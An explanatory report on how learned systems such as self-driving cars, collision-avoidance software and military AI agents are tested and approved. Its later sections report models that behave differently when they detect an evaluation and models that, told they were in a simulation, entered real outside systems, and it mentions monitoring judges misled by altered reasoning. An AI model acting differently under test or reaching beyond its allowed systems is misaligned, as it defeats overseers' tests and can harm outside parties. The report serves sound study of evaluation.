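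In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that they never set a numerical ceiling on what tests can show, though others often cite them as if they had. Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt may now be whether the test software works and can recognise a wrong answer. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The two positions are compatible, since testing can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 but usually not a claim of one in a billion.

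### Independent trials and representative cases

All these numbers assume independent trials and test cases that represent those in use. Both assumptions often fail for learned systems.

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no errors on 3,000 video frames, taken from 100 videos of 30 frames each. If the detector is always either right on every frame of a video or wrong on every frame, the developer has run only 100 trials. That supports a claim that the error rate is below about 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would justify. Counting miles has the same problem, because a thousand trips along one street test much the same situations each time. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times.

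Unrepresentative test cases can weaken the evidence even more. By the distribution-shift bound, an error rate of 0.1% in testing could become 1.1% in use if the distributions of cases in testing and in use are only 0.01 apart. More trials of the same kind would not reduce the extra percentage point. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another, and noted that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others.

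Test cases also stop being representative once developers have used them to fix the system. If a developer corrects three errors and reruns the same 2,995 cases, a perfect score mostly shows that those three errors are fixed.

Testing two systems separately doesn't prove how rarely both will fail on the same case. If each fails in 1 in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail in only one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs for the same task gained far less reliability than this. Some inputs are hard for every program. Similarly, all 12 language models in SaliTrap failed the same 207 questions.

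### Scenario tests

Instead of waiting for dangerous situations to arise, testers can create them. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as judging a vehicle on representative and dangerous traffic situations, not only on total mileage. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Describe the operating domain with a list of variables, such as road layout, weather, light and the movements of other people.
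2. Choose a few values for each variable.
3. Combine the values into scenarios and run the car through them, usually in simulation.
4. Record every collision and near miss, and report coverage, the share of the listed combinations that the tests included.

Six variables with ten values each give a million combinations. Testers can save time by running only enough tests to include every pair of values from different variables, which could take as few as 100 runs. But some failures need three or more conditions at once. In Tempe the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle, at night, where there was no crossing.

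Coverage also measures only the scenarios that someone listed. Cruise's staff thought it unrealistic to track a pedestrian through a crash like the one in San Francisco, so they probably would not have listed that scenario, and their coverage could have reached 100% without it.

To estimate a crash rate from scenario tests, testers need to know what share of real driving each scenario makes up and how often the car fails in it. A single pass in each scenario gives testers very little information about that failure rate.

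### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in a simulation and then corrects the result for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of events x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The steps are:

1. Draw n sequences x₁, …, xₙ from q.
2. Run the car through each one and set A(xᵢ) to 1 if it crashes and 0 if it does not.
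3. Multiply each result by its weight, P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), and take the average:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ A(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is one per million trips, so a tester simulating ordinary traffic would need a million trips, on average, to see one crash. If the tester instead includes a cut-in on half of all simulated trips, the car crashes once in 200 trips. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester multiplies each crash by a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 0.005 × 0.0002, which is again one per million.

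The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every sequence that could cause a crash in real traffic. If the altered traffic never includes a ladder falling off a lorry, the estimate leaves out crashes with ladders, and nothing in the output shows that they are missing. P also has to be right. If cut-ins are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

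### Searching for the likeliest failure

A developer who wants to fix a system may care more about how it is most likely to fail than how often it fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

1. The simulation starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft approaching each other.
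2. At each step, the search program picks a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and earns the logarithm of that disturbance's probability.
3. The system under test responds, and the simulation moves on.
4. If the run ends in a failure, the program earns a fixed reward. If not, it loses points according to how far the run was from a failure, for example the closest distance between the aircraft.
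5. The program repeats this thousands of times, returning more often to choices that scored well.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so once the program has found a failure it looks for a likelier one.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. These are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the program was designed to search for failures.

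In some of the three-aircraft failures, the system gave all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft got no farther apart vertically. The developers already knew about this fault, which suggests the search finds real problems. Many of the other failures required pilots to fly in ways they almost never do.

A search that finds no failure proves little about whether one is possible. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the program found no failure, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one.

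Researchers ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for cases where only ACAS X failed and for cases where only TCAS failed. The first search found 28 in 27,000 results, and the second found 39 in 27,000. A developer could compare the old and new versions of a learned system this way after every update.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

For a long drive among many other vehicles, nobody can choose a good sampling distribution q for importance sampling by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. Training is hard because nearly all driving is uneventful, so the few useful moments get lost in the data.

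1. Simulate traffic that behaves like recorded human drivers.
2. At each moment, estimate whether a crash could follow within a short time, such as a second.
3. Delete the moments when it could not, and join the remaining ones together. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the data.
4. Train the network on what is left to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. Reward it for making the final estimate more precise.
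5. Drive the car under test among these vehicles, and weight each crash as in importance sampling.

The first test used a simulated car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes, since (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30, and therefore about 190 million ordinary runs. With the trained traffic, the same precision took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer.

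Feng and colleagues then ran a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million. The reported speed-up of about 100,000 times comes from this comparison.

The speed-up is real, but it was shown for only part of what makes up a driving scene. Feng and colleagues describe six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Their study mainly covers road geometry and moving objects, all of which were vehicles. Since the other vehicles on the tracks were virtual, the tests also can't show whether the car's sensors would have recognised real ones. A car with the Tempe software could do well in such a test and still lose track of a person pushing a bicycle.

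Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match the simulation of ordinary traffic on average. The estimates match real traffic only as well as that simulation does.

### From simulation to the road

A small modelling choice can make a large difference to a test's results, as simulations of ACAS X show. In the simulation, every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds. In one failure, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second. If both pilots had responded one second earlier, the aircraft would have closed about 140 feet less, more than the 100-foot limit that defines the failure. The simulation also left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots receive, so Lee and colleagues think some of the failures they found are even rarer than their model predicts.

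The Tempe inquiry included both a simulation and a physical test, which is rare. The physical test, with a real car and a dummy, supported the main conclusion of Volvo's simulation, which had assumed perfect sensors. But the test did not repeat the 20 simulated variations, so it can't show how far the simulated success rate was from the real one.

People are probably harder to simulate accurately than brakes. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which extended the ACAS X method to cars, lists more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians as further work. Developers can also check a simulator by repeating a sample of its runs on a track. The sample needs to include runs the car passed as well as crashes, because a simulator that misses real failures is more dangerous than one that produces false ones.

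### Proofs about networks

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that covers every case in a defined set. For a neural network, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount in each pixel value. The simplest method calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each part of the network could take, then checks whether the correct label always scores highest.

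For a single linear score, it is easy to check whether any small change to the inputs could alter the classification. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂, a positive score means "pedestrian", and the inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.8. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5. The score stays positive, so no change within that limit, including one nobody has thought of, can make the system miss the pedestrian.

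In deeper networks the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each unit has to allow for anything from −1 to 1, so it may fail to prove something true. An exact method avoids this by considering whether each unit is on or off. With 50 undecided units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Programs can rule out many of these early, but Lee and colleagues say the main weakness of exhaustive methods in general is that they are hard to scale to large and complex systems.

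Even with a faster verifier, somebody would still have to write down what to prove. Engineers can define "every image within e of this photograph" but not "every image of a pedestrian", which is largely why they need a learned system. A proof about small changes to 10,000 photographs therefore doesn't cover a wheelchair user if none of the photographs shows one. More broadly, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

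Verification is more useful for the hand-written rules around a network than for the network itself. In principle, engineers could prove that a car never discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes, whatever the network outputs. Such a proof would have ruled out one of the faults in Tempe.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

If developers can't test every situation, they can try to make the system detect when it is in a new one. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input seems, and when the score passes a threshold, the system slows down or requests help from a person. The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. Others measure how far an input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

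A detector can miss an unfamiliar input or flag a familiar one. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains a common measure that accounts for both errors, which is the share of familiar inputs a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *RankOOD* (2025) reports this measure for a model trained on CIFAR-10. The simplest detector flagged 48% of familiar images when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training images, and 32% when they were very different.

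If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector with a 48% false alarm rate would flag about 480 familiar images for every unfamiliar one that appeared. A car that braked at every alarm would be useless, and a supervisor who got that many alarms would soon ignore them.

Newer and larger tests are no more encouraging. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on a collection of 3.1 million pictures of small objects, such as grains, nuts and glass, falling through a sorting machine. They conclude that reliable detection is still unsolved, even when the unfamiliar pictures look nothing like the training ones. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not trained on labelled examples had a typical score within 0.01 of 0.5, the score for guessing. This shows that a detector can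 fail almost completely, though the task is very different from recognising pedestrians.

It is also hard to know in advance which detector to use. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 domains. The detector with the best average failed badly on ImageNet, while the one with the best worst-case result did badly on two other sets of images. Detectors for learned controllers, which steer a machine from moment to moment, must also be quick. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested nine kinds of disturbance and found that the hard ones still caused many errors, even with the best detector for each.

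Mistakes in a test can make a detector look better or worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326, worse than guessing, on a class of documents that was supposed to be unfamiliar but had been included in the training data by mistake. After the researchers removed the class and retrained the model, the detector scored 0.911 on it.

In theory, detecting unfamiliar inputs should be difficult. The best possible score for an input is the ratio of its probability among unfamiliar inputs to its probability among familiar ones. To calculate it, a developer would have to know what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, and could then train the system on them instead. Even a perfect detector would not catch every error, because models also get familiar inputs wrong.

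### What each method can find

| Method | Known kinds of failure | Unknown kinds of failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | If common enough | If common enough | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Scenario tests | Yes | Only within the listed conditions | Only with data on how common each scenario is |
| Importance sampling, including dense reinforcement learning | Yes | New sequences of simulated events | Yes, for the simulated traffic |
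| Adaptive stress testing | Yes | New causes of a failure the tester has defined | No |
| Formal verification | Can rule out a defined failure for a defined set of inputs | No | No |
| Detectors | Not their purpose | Some, during use | No |

Only random trials and detectors can reveal a failure that is missing from both the tester's list and the simulator. Random trials must be run in very large numbers to do so, and detectors often miss such failures.

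Combining methods helps, but it has limits. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a good record with similar products, followed by a long test without failure, justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Stress tests can also invalidate earlier results. If one reveals a fault and the developer retrains the network to remove it, the earlier error-free trials tested a different network, so the developer has to restart the count of 2,995.

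## How militaries and regulators test and approve systems

After a developer tests a system, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough to put it into use. In the United States, three senior officials make that decision for many new autonomous weapons. In Europe, a government authority has to approve a self-driving car before its maker can sell it. Both have to judge from the test results how the system will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that others can check it.

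### A worked assurance case

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument explains why observations from tests support a claim about the system in use.

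Suppose an army wants software to pick out tanks from an observation post. The claim is that in daylight and clear weather, at distances of one to three kilometres, it will label fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks. The evidence is a test on 2,995 pictures of civilian vehicles without an error, which is enough for 95% confidence if the argument holds. Each step of the argument could fail:

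| Step in the argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Each picture was an independent trial | Many pictures show the same few vehicles |
| The pictures resemble what the camera will record in use | The post overlooks farmland, but the testers photographed city traffic |
| The army will use the software that the testers tested | The developer retrains the model after the test |
| Soldiers will use it only in the stated conditions | A unit leaves it running at dusk |

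For example, one in 50 vehicles near the post might be a tractor with a raised front loader, and the software might label half of these as tanks. Its error rate would then be at least 1%, ten times the claimed limit, although every test result would still be true.

The claim also doesn't establish whether 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. If 20,000 civilian vehicles pass the post in a month, the software could label up to about 20 of them as tanks and the claim would still be true. The army might add a second claim, that a soldier checks every label and rejects nearly all the wrong ones. That claim would need its own evidence, because having a soldier check the labels doesn't show how many errors the soldier catches.

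### US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, contains the main US rules on autonomous weapons. The rules are meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Testers must use realistic conditions, allow for an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

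The directive defines failure broadly, including human error, enemy deception and unanticipated situations as well as software faults. But it sets no maximum error rate. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so two weapons with very different error rates could both comply.

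Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before fielding, they must verify that the tests were realistic, that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

Some weapons are exempt from this review but must still be tested. They include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. Patriot batteries probably belong to the second group, although they caused the best-documented unintended engagements, in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) welcomed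 the stronger review requirements but criticised these waivers and the policy's ambiguous key terms.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't seem to cover decision-support systems such as Maven Smart System, even when a strike depends on their output. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would probably bring much targeting software under the directive.

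Learned systems also make it hard to decide when a weapon needs a new review. A modified weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. D'Amour and colleagues' experiment showed that retraining a network on the same data can change which images it gets wrong, yet such retraining may not look like a substantial difference. The directive does require new tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse.

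Outsiders can't judge how well the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons works. In 2019 the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

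### The 2026 revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. He also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but parts of the 2023 text may have changed since then.

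Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and also studied automation bias, is less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. That priority is a good reason to expect thorough tests for failures that could lose a battle or kill American soldiers, but a weaker reason to expect the same care over failures that harm only civilians.

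A department official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it doesn't define, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed even the judgment requirement for operators.

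A draft U.S. Senate defence bill would make the existing review a legal requirement and add criteria for testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and the Pentagon to collect data on failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Who does the testing

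The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services that buy the weapons. The office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the programmes it oversees have met them. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A separate Pentagon guidebook from 2025 covers tests during development.

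In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to about 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. The staff cuts leave fewer people to challenge a service that wants to field a weapon quickly, though they don't prove that any weapon has gone untested, because the armed services still run their own tests.

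The Pentagon also rates how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9, called Technology Readiness Levels. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five additional criteria:

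1. The system's behaviour matches its commanders' goals and rules.
2. Test results justify confidence in it.
3. Someone is responsible for overseeing it after deployment.
4. Its training and test data suit the mission.
5. Its users understand what it can and cannot do.

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so high accuracy could not make up for poor data. Browne and Bailey accept that the first is partly a value judgement and that nobody can test it completely.

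### British rules and the legal review of weapons

British policy covers more kinds of software. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, including systems that only give advice. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore need an assessment even if nobody considered it a weapon, though the amount of evidence required depends on the project. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects.

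Many countries are also legally required to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own rules. States do not have to publish their reviews and rarely do.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon that uses machine learning need test results, because its legality depends partly on how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good results are enough when nobody can explain how the system reached its answers. It might have been right for the wrong reasons, for example by relying on a shortcut, and the same process could produce a disastrous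 answer in use.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it for more dangerous uses. He accepts that people also make mistakes, but thinks others can identify and learn from them, while an AI system's errors may stay unexplained. The long dispute over the USS Vincennes suggests that human errors can also be hard to explain.

Legal reviewers have to consider only the circumstances in which a state intends to use a weapon. Boothby therefore wants tests to reproduce the kinds, sources and quantity of data that the system will receive. He also writes that testers must have a complete list of the causes of failure and test for all of them, which is impossible if some failures are unforeseeable. Testers could more realistically list the causes they have considered, and the reviewer could limit the weapon's use to the conditions tested.

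### Approving vehicles

Rules for self-driving cars rely more openly on assurance cases. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, but no set mileage or passing score. Its main author was Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Developers have to work through long lists of possible hazards, get an independent assessment, and track measurements while the cars are in use that could prove a claim false. If a company claims that its cars always stop for school buses, one failure to stop is evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

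ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise in cars even when every part works as designed, as apparently happened in the Cruise crash. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives. They also have to search for unknown hazards and, because nobody can count the ones they missed, argue that the search was thorough enough.

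Neither standard is compulsory in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA acts mainly after problems appear. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, a higher standard than the average driver in crash statistics.

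In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require developers to have a safety case and a safety management system, and to report problems in use. An authority would audit both the safety case and the management system, and test the car. The working party's parent body was due to vote on the draft in June, and a regulation adopted then would come into force in early 2027.

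Militaries could copy much of this. But while a taxi company can restrict its cars to mapped streets and good weather, Richard and colleagues point out that the conditions of military command are harder to specify in advance, and that an enemy may be trying to exploit the system's weaknesses.

### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

Richard and colleagues, writing in August 2026, examined whether military testing methods work for AI agents, which are AI models that use memory and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In June, the Pentagon had announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

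Researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions in four groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | Why this may fail for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort its behaviour into types and test examples of each | It works out new actions as it goes |
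| Specifiability | They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | It connects to a fixed set of tools and systems | It can gain tools and other agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from the same process | Each step affects later ones, and its memory can change |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without a software update |
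| Stability | Its objective stays the same | It changes priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did in separate tests | Agents act on each other's unpredictable messages |
| Supervisability | A person can understand it and intervene in time | It may be too fast, opaque or changeable |

One of the researchers' scenarios shows why sorting behaviour into types is difficult. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit. It also proposes that, an hour before the main attack begins, the unit protecting that attack be moved. A tester might count both as "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless maintenance move.

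In another scenario, an AI agent keeps a record of the ships in an area for successive crews. It stores its own inferences alongside sensor reports, and a new officer can't tell them apart. Nobody retests the system, because its software hasn't changed.

Small variations can also build up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 2% chance of departing from a sound plan at each one, about a third of its runs will include a departure (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). An early departure could affect everything that follows. Someone who tested only single steps would find the agent 98% reliable.

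Testing parts separately can be equally misleading. One agent may plan supplies, another strikes and a third surveillance, each correctly but on different timetables. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3% using either model alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the 43% figure is not an estimate of how often a command system would fail.

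Richard and colleagues conclude that even when testers follow every procedure and report accurate results, those results may not support a claim about the agent in use. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the weak part of the assurance case is the argument connecting the results to the claim.

This conclusion comes from analysis rather than experiments or operational trials, and most of the literature the researchers used predates the deployment of agents. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, and they left out conventional machine learning, such as software that only recognises targets. The review is good evidence of a gap in published testing methods, but it can't show how often agents will fail.

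### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues think testers may still be able to support narrower claims, and they propose ten. Some of the most promising are about limits on the agent's job and actions. An army might trust an agent to propose supply routes under stated conditions, but not to propose strikes. A separate program could block certain actions, such as reassigning a unit without a commander's approval, before they take effect. Such a program works whatever the model produces, but it can only enforce rules that engineers can define precisely, which excludes a rule like "do what the commander meant".

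Testers can check an agent's steps as well as its final answer, since it might reach a good answer after taking an unsafe action. Checking thousands of steps by hand is expensive, so some developers use another language model as a judge. In one benchmark, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, altering an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to finding problems than to certifying a system.

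To detect changes in an agent's behaviour over time, testers first need to measure how much its runs normally vary. They can repeat a task many times with the same software and starting memory and record the spread. Later they can run the agent in use and a frozen copy on the same inputs, and investigate if the results differ by more than that spread. Normal variation can be large, and in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents it was larger than the reported effects.

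None of the ten claims establishes that a person can supervise the agent, because that would require experiments with people. This gap is serious because armies often present human approval as the main safeguard. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough.

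### Models that behave differently in tests

A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave differently. In a safety report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests gives a more precise measure of its behaviour in tests, but not of its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 of 1,000 tests but in 1 of 50 real tasks. A developer could run 100,000 tests and estimate the first rate closely without discovering that the second is 20 times higher.

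A model can also mistake real use for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which models that had been told they were in a simulation entered real outside systems. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These were cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how a model would behave in a weapon or a headquarters. But armies often use the same software for exercises and operations, and a model that mistook one for the other could be dangerous.

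No advanced general-purpose model is publicly known to operate inside a US autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers such models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. For other uses, testers can base tests on real tasks, so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests, and compare the results with records from actual use. They can also limit what the model can access, which protects outside systems even if the model misjudges whether it is in a test.

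### Releasing systems in stages

Supporters of staged release argue that some evidence arises only in use, such as how an agent's memory changes over months or how much its users come to rely on it. An army would start with a few users and low-risk tasks, monitor the results, and expand use only if the results stayed good. Richard and colleagues describe approval under such a scheme as a continuing decision, in which test evidence would expire under stated conditions and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

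Critics object that this moves the risk of testing onto civilians, who have not agreed to take part. Suppose 1 in 100 of a targeting program's recommendations is a mistaken attack on civilians, and nobody catches the errors before the strikes. In a first stage of 100 strikes, the chance of at least one such attack is about 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the first stage would reveal no problem and the army would expand the program.

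Monitoring also works only if someone finds out who each strike hit. A taxi company usually learns about a serious crash from the car's records, the police or the injured person. After the Barisha strike, the US military rejected the survivor's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. If an army doesn't count its mistakes, a first stage will look successful no matter how many there are.

An army can test a program on live data without exposing civilians to its errors. Analysts work without seeing the program's output, and the army compares the two sets of conclusions afterwards. This would reveal many problems the program has with unfamiliar data. It would not show whether analysts accept wrong advice too easily, and it would miss errors that the program and the analysts share, such as those caused by an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike.

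Staged release is easiest to justify where people can reverse early mistakes, such as in supply planning. For targeting, the critics' objection is strong unless the army has first run the program this way and lets people outside the firing unit investigate the harm. The Senate's proposed record of failures and near misses would help, but Liang reported in the summer that the bill's path through Congress was uncertain.
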